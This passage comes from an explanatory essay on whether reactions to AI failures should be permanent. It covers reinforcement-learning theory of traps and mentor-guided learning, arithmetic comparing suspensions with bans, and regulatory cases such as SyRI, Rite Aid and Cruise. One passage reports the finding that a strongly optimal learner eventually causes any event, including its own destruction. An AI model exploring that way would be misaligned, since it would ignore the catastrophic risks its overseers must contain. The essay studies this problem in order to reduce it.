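Cohen and colleagues also prove a more worrying result about any learner that is certain to become strongly optimal in every environment a computer could simulate. If its actual environment offers no way of earning nearly the maximum reward forever, then for any event, the learner will eventually either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. This happens because the learner must keep trying everything to rule out a better strategy. Since its own destruction is one such event, it ends up either destroyed or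 too restricted to destroy itself. A developer that explored this thoroughly would eventually try whatever gets its system banned, unless it first lost the chance.

Judging a learner from its current position is a poor way to decide whether to launch a service, though it is still reasonable for some purposes, such as assessing a new manager who takes over a suspended service.

*Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) shows that if a learner can recover from its mistakes, and its preference for early rewards meets certain conditions, asymptotic optimality also keeps its ordinary regret growing more slowly than time. Without recoverability, regret can grow in proportion to time even for a learner that knows its environment perfectly and follows the best policy for its own goals, because it may value early rewards so much that it accepts a permanent loss later.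 A start-up that needs revenue this year might knowingly risk a ban for the same reason.

### How much is a second chance worth?

A simple example shows how much a permanent reaction to a failure changes a developer's decisions. Suppose a product will be obsolete in 120 months and has a 2% chance of a serious failure in each month it runs. In the first case, every failure leads to a nine-month suspension, about as long as Uber kept its test cars off public roads after its fatal crash.

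The system runs for an average of 1 / 0.02 = 50 months per failure and then spends nine months suspended. It therefore runs for 50 of every 59 months:

120 × 50 / 59 = 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.02) ≈ 102 months

This is a long-run average, but an exact calculation for a system that starts out running also gives about 102.

Now suppose that the first failure is final. The system runs in the first month for certain, in the second with probability 0.98, in the third with probability 0.98², and so on. The sum over 120 months is

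(1 − 0.98¹²⁰) / 0.02 ≈ 46 months

The developer loses more than half of its expected operating time, although the system is as safe as before. The system has about a 9% chance of running for all 120 months without a failure.

The developer might prefer to launch later with a safer system. If d months of extra work would halve the monthly risk to 1%, and the product will become obsolete on the same date anyway, the longest worthwhile delay is the one that leaves expected operating time unchanged. With suspensions, this means solving

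(120 − d) / (1 + 9 × 0.01) = 120 / (1 + 9 × 0.02)

which gives a delay of about 9 months. If the first failure is final, the equation is

(1 − 0.99¹²⁰⁻ᵈ) / 0.01 = (1 − 0.98¹²⁰) / 0.02

and the delay is about 59 months.

| | Nine-month suspensions | First failure final |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Months running at 2% risk | 102 | 46 |
| Months running at 1% risk, with no delay | 110 | 70 |
| Longest delay worth accepting to halve the risk | 9 months | 59 months |

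A developer whose product could be permanently banned should therefore be willing to spend almost half the product's life making it safer, though a substantial risk of a ban would remain. To have a 90% chance of running for all 120 months, the product would need a monthly risk below 0.09%, less than a twentieth of its initial level.

These figures are based on the assumption that the developer can reduce the risk without operating in public. If some faults appear only in public, as Microsoft argued about Bing Chat, part of the 59 months would be wasted. A final reaction makes testing before launch much more valuable, but it takes away the developer's best source of information about what to fix.

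The example also leaves out learning after launch, since the risk stays at 2% no matter how many failures the developer has had. If each suspension led to a repair that lowered the risk, the system would run for more than 102 months in the first case. The second case would not change, because the developer would never get to use the repair.

### Learning by asking for help

A surgeon in training can watch someone else perform a dangerous step before attempting it, instead of learning only by trial and error. Plaut and colleagues use this idea to recover a guarantee in MDPs with traps, by giving the learner a mentor it can consult.

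At each step the learner sees its situation and may ask the mentor, who shows what they would do. The learner's regret is how much less total reward it earns than the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. Regret therefore includes all the reward the learner loses by falling into a trap. If the mentor would have reached Heaven and the learner goes to Hell, the learner's regret grows with every remaining step.

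The algorithm combines an ordinary learner, which predicts what the mentor would do, with a check for unfamiliar situations:

1. The ordinary learner proposes an action.
2. The algorithm looks for the most similar past situation in which it asked for help and the mentor chose that same action.
3. If that situation is similar enough, the algorithm takes the proposed action. Otherwise it asks the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
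4. It also asks at random from time to time, so that the ordinary learner keeps improving.

The ordinary learner makes relatively few wrong predictions, and each one that gets past the check is nearly harmless because the mentor chose the same action in a very similar situation. The algorithm requires closer similarity for longer deployments. The number of wrong predictions grows with the length of the deployment, but the harm each one can do shrinks faster, so the total extra chance of catastrophe falls towards zero.

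The proof depends on several assumptions. The most important is local generalization, which means that what the mentor does in one situation is almost as good in a similar one. The mentor's policy does not have to be optimal, but it must belong to a known class simple enough to learn from examples. The learner must also see its situation fully and measure similarity perfectly.

An earlier paper, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024), proves that local generalization is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, then in some cases any learner must either keep asking for help or almost certainly cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would certainly avoid one.

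Under their assumptions, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues prove that regret and the number of questions grow more slowly than time. The learner's average performance therefore approaches the mentor's, and the learner asks for help less and less often. They believe this is the first such guarantee for MDPs with traps and infinitely many states.

The guarantee is far too weak for practical use. If it takes n numbers to describe a situation, regret grows roughly as T to the power (2n + 1) / (2n + 2). With one number, halving the bound on average regret takes 16 times as long. With ten, it takes about four million times as long, and a robotaxi needs far more than ten to describe a street. Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm is not ready for practical use and suggest that giving the learner some data in advance could improve the bounds considerably.

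In Cruise's crash, the car's software mistook the collision for an ordinary side impact, so a system that asked for help only when it detected something unusual might well have driven on anyway. Koopman's remote-approval rule is less elegant, but it requires the software to detect only that the car has hit a person, not that the situation is unfamiliar.

The mentor also has to be paying attention, which the safety driver in Uber's fatal crash was not.

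### Two other ways to use a mentor

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) had already proved a similar guarantee for a simpler world, with finitely many states and a finite list of hypotheses about how the world works. Its learner picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to how likely it seems, and follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, the learner checks whether the action is safe under every hypothesis that is still plausible. If not, it lets an advisor choose.

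Kosoy requires more of the advisor, who must never enter a trap and must have some chance of taking the best action in every state. With such an advisor, the learner approaches the best possible performance, even if the advisor's own performance is mediocre. This guarantee would suit a developer whose staff are careful but slow.

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes a pessimistic learner that keeps a large set of possible models of the world and chooses the policy that does best under the worst of the models it rates as plausible. The learner defers to its mentor when the mentor seems likely to do considerably better, or when every option looks disastrous in the worst case.

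Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic learner will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, within a very broad class of events. The designers do not have to list these events in advance, which matters for public failures because a developer can rarely write down everything that might outrage people. But the same pessimism makes the learner less likely to take new actions that are harmless.

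| | Plaut and colleagues | Kosoy | Cohen and Hutter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The world | Infinitely many states | Finitely many states and hypotheses | Can depend on the whole past |
| The mentor | Follows a learnable policy | Avoids every trap and sometimes acts optimally | Must avoid a failure for the learner to be likely to avoid it |
| Performance approaches | The mentor's | The best possible | At least the mentor's, from the learner's current position |
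| Limit on regret in finite time | Yes | Yes | No |

Cohen and Hutter's performance guarantee has the weakness described earlier, because it measures performance from the learner's current position. The protection against traps comes from their separate result about unprecedented events. Their learner is also impossible to compute except in very simple cases.

None of these methods protects a learner from its mentor's mistakes in general. A mentor can show a car how to drive past roadworks, but few people can reliably predict what will cause a public scandal. Microsoft, for example, did not foresee the attack on Tay.

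### Where the model does not fit

In an MDP, the chance of a ban depends only on the current state and the developer's action. Real regulators and users also consider how a company has behaved, as the California DMV probably did with Cruise.

A modeller can partly solve this by adding states, such as "running and trusted" and "running and distrusted". A single failure might then lead to suspension for a trusted system and a ban for a distrusted one, which would make the value of candour measurable. But each added detail multiplies the number of states, which worsens the bounds. The developer also cannot observe how far a regulator trusts it, but Plaut and colleagues assume the learner fully observes its state.

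The probabilities in the model are also fixed, although laws and public opinion change. Jaksch and colleagues partly address this with a version of their algorithm that restarts periodically. If the MDP changes a limited number of times, the average regret still shrinks, only more slowly. California rewrote its rules for driverless cars once in eight years, which would be manageable. But the result requires a finite diameter after every change, so it would not cover a permanent ban.

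Regulators and users may also reverse their decisions. If a regulator lifts bans after ten years on average, the diameter is finite again and the usual guarantee technically applies, but it is of little help to a developer whose product will be obsolete in ten years. Similarly, users who have left because of the hot stove effect might come back eventually, but perhaps not while the developer can still wait.

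Developers usually don't know in advance whether a failure will lead to a permanent ban. Suppose that in the 120-month example, one failure in four does, and the others lead to nine-month suspensions. The system would run for about 82 months on average, and halving the risk would justify a delay of about 22 months, more than twice as long as if every failure led to a suspension. Even if most reactions to AI failures are temporary, a modest chance of a permanent one should make developers much more cautious.

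## Should some reactions be permanent?

The prospect of a permanent ban makes developers more careful, but that alone does not justify imposing one. Defenders of permanent bans argue that some systems have a purpose no repair could make acceptable, and that companies will hide their failures unless hiding them has far worse consequences than admitting them. Opponents reply that a ban gives up the system's later benefits and prevents people from gathering evidence that might show the ban was a mistake.

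### Systems that no repair would help

Most proposals for dealing with a harmful algorithm assume that its owner should fix it. Scholars of "refusal", which Johnson and colleagues define as the act of saying no, reject this assumption for some systems. In their view, asking how to improve a system skips the question of whether anyone should have built it. They draw on feminist and decolonial thought, and one group wrote the Feminist Data Manifest-No, a declaration refusing to take part in harmful uses of data.

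Greater accuracy can make some AI systems more harmful. If a surveillance tool is harmful because it helps officials imprison more people or separate more families, a version with fewer errors may do more of both. A permanent ban would then prevent little useful evidence from being gathered, because a lower error rate would not answer the objection.

The Dutch welfare-fraud system SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie) is a good test of this argument. Under a law in force from 2014, public bodies such as city councils, the tax authority and benefits agencies could ask the social affairs minister to combine their data to look for possible fraud. The software gave people points for each risk indicator they matched, and more points for rarer ones. Government analysts then checked those who scored above a threshold, and the minister could issue a "risk report" marking someone as worth investigating.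 Nobody had to tell people that SyRI had processed their data or that they were the subject of a risk report.

The government used SyRI only in what it called problem districts. Human Rights Watch argued in *Dutch Ruling a Victory for Rights of the Poor* (2020) that people who need benefits are "rights-holders whose privacy matters, and not suspects". A more accurate SyRI would still have treated everyone in a poor neighbourhood as a possible fraudster.

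The Hague District Court stopped SyRI in February 2020, but on narrower grounds (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*, 2020). The court accepted that fighting fraud was a good enough reason to interfere with people's private lives, and that officials could use risk profiles in some circumstances. It ruled against the SyRI law "in its current form" because outsiders could not check how the system worked. The risk model was secret even from the judges, so they could not tell whether it was biased against poor people or immigrants. No independent body reviewed each project in advance, and the judges found it "hard to imagine any type of personal data" that SyRI could not use.

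The government could in principle have fixed all of these faults by publishing the model, using less data and appointing an independent reviewer. The court also left in force a separate provision that let agencies share data to fight fraud, so its decision ended SyRI but did not rule out a successor.

Nearly three years later, Lighthouse Reports' *The Algorithm Addiction* described how Dutch agencies were still profiling dozens of low-income neighbourhoods in much the same way. One risk indicator was being a single mother who had had a baby while on welfare. In a memo, the Dutch social affairs ministry called the link that journalists had drawn between these projects and SyRI unjustified (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid, 2023). This dispute over how similar the projects were shows the weakness of closing one named system. People who object to a system's purpose need a law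 against the practice, such as the EU's ban on nudification apps.

Greater openness does not satisfy every critic. In March 2025, a Dutch data-sharing law took effect for four existing partnerships that deal with matters such as organised crime, money laundering and domestic violence, according to the Government of the Netherlands' *Entry into effect of the Data Processing by Partnerships Act* (2024). The law does not revive SyRI, and the technology news site Computable reported that people would receive a notice when the partners exchanged their data. The trade union FNV, which had joined the case against SyRI, still opposed the law.

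### Making concealment cost more than disclosure

Suppose a company discovers a serious failure that nobody else has noticed. If it tells the regulator, it faces a nine-month suspension. If it says nothing, there is a 30% chance that the regulator will find out and impose a penalty worth P months of operation. Disclosure is cheaper on average only if

0.3 × P > 9, so P > 30

If the regulator imposed nine months in both cases, a company that concealed a failure would face only 2.7 months on average. Cruise also paid about $2.1 million in penalties for its incomplete disclosures, far too little to change this calculation for a business that cost GM more than $1 billion a year.

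However, a penalty worth more than 30 months does not have to be permanent. With a five-year ban, the average loss from concealment would be 0.3 × 60 = 18 months, twice the loss from disclosure. For a product with ten years left before it becomes obsolete, a five-year ban makes disclosure the better choice if the chance of discovery is above 15%, and a permanent ban does so above 7.5%. Permanence therefore helps only when the chance is between those two figures. A regulator could also use inspections or whistleblowers to raise the chance of discovery. If it rose to 60%, a penalty worth more than 15 months would be enough.

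A permanent ban may not deter a company that has little left to lose. If its product will be obsolete in 20 months, a company facing a 30% chance of a ban loses at most six months on the market on average, which is less than the nine-month suspension. A large fine or the prosecution of individual managers would work better in that case.

The same arithmetic is an argument against permanent bans for honest failures. If the regulator would ban a ten-year product even after a prompt report, the company loses 120 months by disclosing the failure and an average of 36 by concealing it. The regulator can't punish concealment with a longer ban, so the company does better to keep quiet unless discovery is certain or the regulator can add another penalty. Regulators need to punish companies that hide a failure much more severely than those that report one.

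This example assumes that companies weigh their options this way, and it doesn't show how often they do. Regulators can also mistake confusion for concealment. Cruise and California's DMV never agreed on how much of the crash video the department had seen, and a permanent penalty would be a harsh way to settle such a dispute.

### What would a permanent ban on self-driving cars cost?

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND, an American research organisation, made a well-known estimate of the harm from keeping an imperfect technology off the market. They modelled American road deaths in 500 possible futures. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of them.

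| | Early introduction | Waiting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that point | 10% better than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths in this comparison, mainly because the early cars save lives for 20 more years. They also improve faster, because the software learns from the miles it drives. *The Enemy of Good* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), the full study, found no case in which waiting led to fewer deaths in the long term, although in some cases the totals were similar. The model counts lives saved against a future without self-driving cars, so a permanent ban would save none of the 1.1 million.

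The early scenario did not happen, because nobody could buy a fully self-driving car in 2020. Companies instead introduced the technology through small fleets of robotaxis. The model is therefore better evidence of why delay can lead to deaths than of how many deaths any actual decision has caused.

Deaths are also too rare to show quickly whether a new fleet is safer than human drivers. Americans have roughly one road death for every 80 to 90 million miles they drive. A fleet as safe as those drivers would have about one death in 100 million miles, so even a fleet that covered that distance without a death might be no safer. Injuries are much more common, so researchers can use them to judge safety sooner, provided that they compare the cars with people driving on similar roads. Kalra and Groves acknowledged in 2017 that there was no accepted way to tell whether a car had become safer than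 a human driver.

The strongest objection to using this model against permanent bans is that it covers a whole technology rather than a single company. Waymo kept carrying passengers after Cruise stopped, so banning one company leads to far fewer deaths than banning all of them. The model also assumes that the cars keep getting safer, but Waymo's first freeway fix failed within months. It also adds up lives regardless of whose they are, although a pedestrian killed by an early self-driving car may never have agreed to the experiment.

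Kalra thought the right standard for putting the cars on sale was probably somewhere between slightly better than people and nearly perfect. She warned that a backlash against one crash "could grind the industry to a halt". Critics might point out that her husband ran Nuro, a company developing self-driving vehicles. RAND disclosed this and said that neither he nor his companies had influenced the peer-reviewed study.

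The same argument is much weaker for a system with smaller benefits. Users lose very little from a permanent block on Google Photos' gorilla label, even if the software could now apply it correctly.

### Rite Aid's five-year ban

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) tried a middle course with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. According to the FTC, Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of shops between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of shoplifting or other trouble. The software produced thousands of false matches, and staff followed, searched or expelled innocent customers. *Statement of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (Bedoya, 2023) describes a case in which an employee searched an 11-year-old girl. False alerts were more likely in shops in mainly Black and Asian areas.

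The FTC also alleged that Rite Aid did not ask how accurate the software was before using it, did not tell customers about it, and discouraged staff from revealing it. An internal presentation on expanding the program listed only one risk, "media attention and customer acceptance". This suggests that fear of a public reaction can make a company more secretive instead of more careful. Rite Aid settled without admitting the allegations. According to Fox Business' *FTC bans Rite Aid's use of AI facial recognition*, the company said it "fundamentally" disagreed with them and had run only a pilot in a limited number of stores.

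The FTC announced its settlement with Rite Aid in December 2023, and a federal judge approved it the following February. The *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2024) barred the company for five years from using facial recognition for security or surveillance in its shops or online. The ban did not cover identity checks on employees who consented or medical uses to which patients agreed. Rite Aid also had to delete the customer photos it had used and any models or algorithms built from them, so it could not simply switch the old system back on.

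The end of the five years would not have been enough for a return. For the rest of the order's 20-year term, Rite Aid would have had to:

- test the system before using it and at least once a year afterwards, under realistic conditions and with the consent of the people it tested
- measure whether error rates differed by race, sex, age or disability
- tell customers when it added them to the database or acted against them because of a match, with limited exceptions for safety
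- investigate complaints, and stop using the system if it could not remove a substantial risk of harm

The order required scientific evidence that the system's results were "likely to be accurate" but set no maximum error rate. That standard leaves more room for argument than Virginia's 98% threshold for police software. Rite Aid would have judged its own evidence first, although the FTC could demand records and interview staff.

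Bedoya, one of the three FTC commissioners who approved the settlement, praised these conditions but called them a baseline. He wanted companies that broke the law in future to accept an independent assessor. He also saw a strong argument that there are "some decisions that should not be automated at all", and urged legislators who wanted more protection to pass laws. The FTC could judge how Rite Aid had used facial recognition, but a legislature is better placed to decide whether any shop should use it.

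Because Rite Aid has since closed, nobody will find out whether the conditions would have worked.

### What the alternatives preserve and risk

The FTC combined a fixed term with conditions for return. Regulators can also restrict part of a service or schedule a review of the rule.

| Device | What it preserves | Main risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed term | A known end date | The term ends before the fault is fixed, or long after |
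| Partial restriction | Some income, and evidence from continued use | The fault also affects the part still running |
| Published conditions | A reason to pay for a repair | The conditions are vague, or easy to meet only on paper |
| Scheduled review | A chance to correct a bad rule | Officials postpone the review or treat it as a formality |

Combining the devices can cover some of these weaknesses. Rite Aid's conditions would have protected customers if the technology was still poor after five years, but the fixed term would have kept out a good system that was ready after two. Waymo's freeway restriction has no minimum term and makes return depend on evidence, which suits a company whose cars are still collecting evidence on other roads. A minimum term makes more sense as a penalty for concealment, because a company that could return as soon as it fixed a fault would lose little by having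 hidden it.

A scheduled review works only if missing it has a consequence. The European Commission, for example, missed its review of the AI Act's prohibited practices. An automatic end date, like the one in California's ban on facial recognition in police body cameras, counters the tendency of regulations to stay in place once adopted, but it can also remove a protection that people still need.

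### Where the two sides disagree

One way to tell whether critics object to a system or to its purpose is to ask if they would accept a version that never made a mistake. Most of the FTC's case against Rite Aid would have disappeared if the software had identified every shoplifter correctly. Winters's (2024) objection in *FTC's Strong Rite Aid Enforcement Order Is a Warning to Companies* would have remained, because he thinks facial recognition surveillance can be harmful in any context. A five-year ban makes sense when critics object to the system, but it only postpones the dispute when they object to its purpose.

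SyRI's critics had objections of both kinds. Tijmen Wisman, who chairs one of the groups that sued, told Lighthouse Reports that their main complaint was that "unsuspecting citizens were exposed to massive amounts of opaque surveillance". The government could have told people about the surveillance and made it less opaque, but making it less massive would have meant giving up much of SyRI's purpose.

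The owner's honesty matters for a more practical reason. Regulators usually depend on a company's own data to judge whether it has fixed a fault, so a company that has misled them is harder to readmit safely. But an independent assessor of the kind Bedoya proposed could supply evidence that does not depend on the company's word. Dishonesty is therefore a good reason for a long exclusion and outside checks, but a weaker reason for a permanent ban on the product, especially if the people responsible have left.

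People also disagree about how much weight to give those who would suffer from a second failure. Users of a chatbot like Iruda can mostly decide whether to try it again, but pedestrians, shoppers and people on benefits often can't choose whether a system is used on or around them. The Rite Aid order addressed this by requiring the company to consider whether customers could avoid the system without losing access to its shops.

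Second chances would be fairer if owners compensated the people their algorithms had harmed, but Johnson and colleagues found that most owners of abandoned algorithms paid them nothing. Arkansas paid $460,000 to three people whose home care an algorithm had severely cut, while hundreds of others in a similar position received nothing. An owner that keeps the gains from a second attempt while others bear the losses is likely to try again too soon.

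People who bear a system's risk without choosing it can still benefit from its return. Pedestrians may be safer with a robotaxi that has failed once than with the human drivers it would replace. But the shoppers whom Rite Aid's staff wrongly searched had much less to gain from another attempt at facial recognition.
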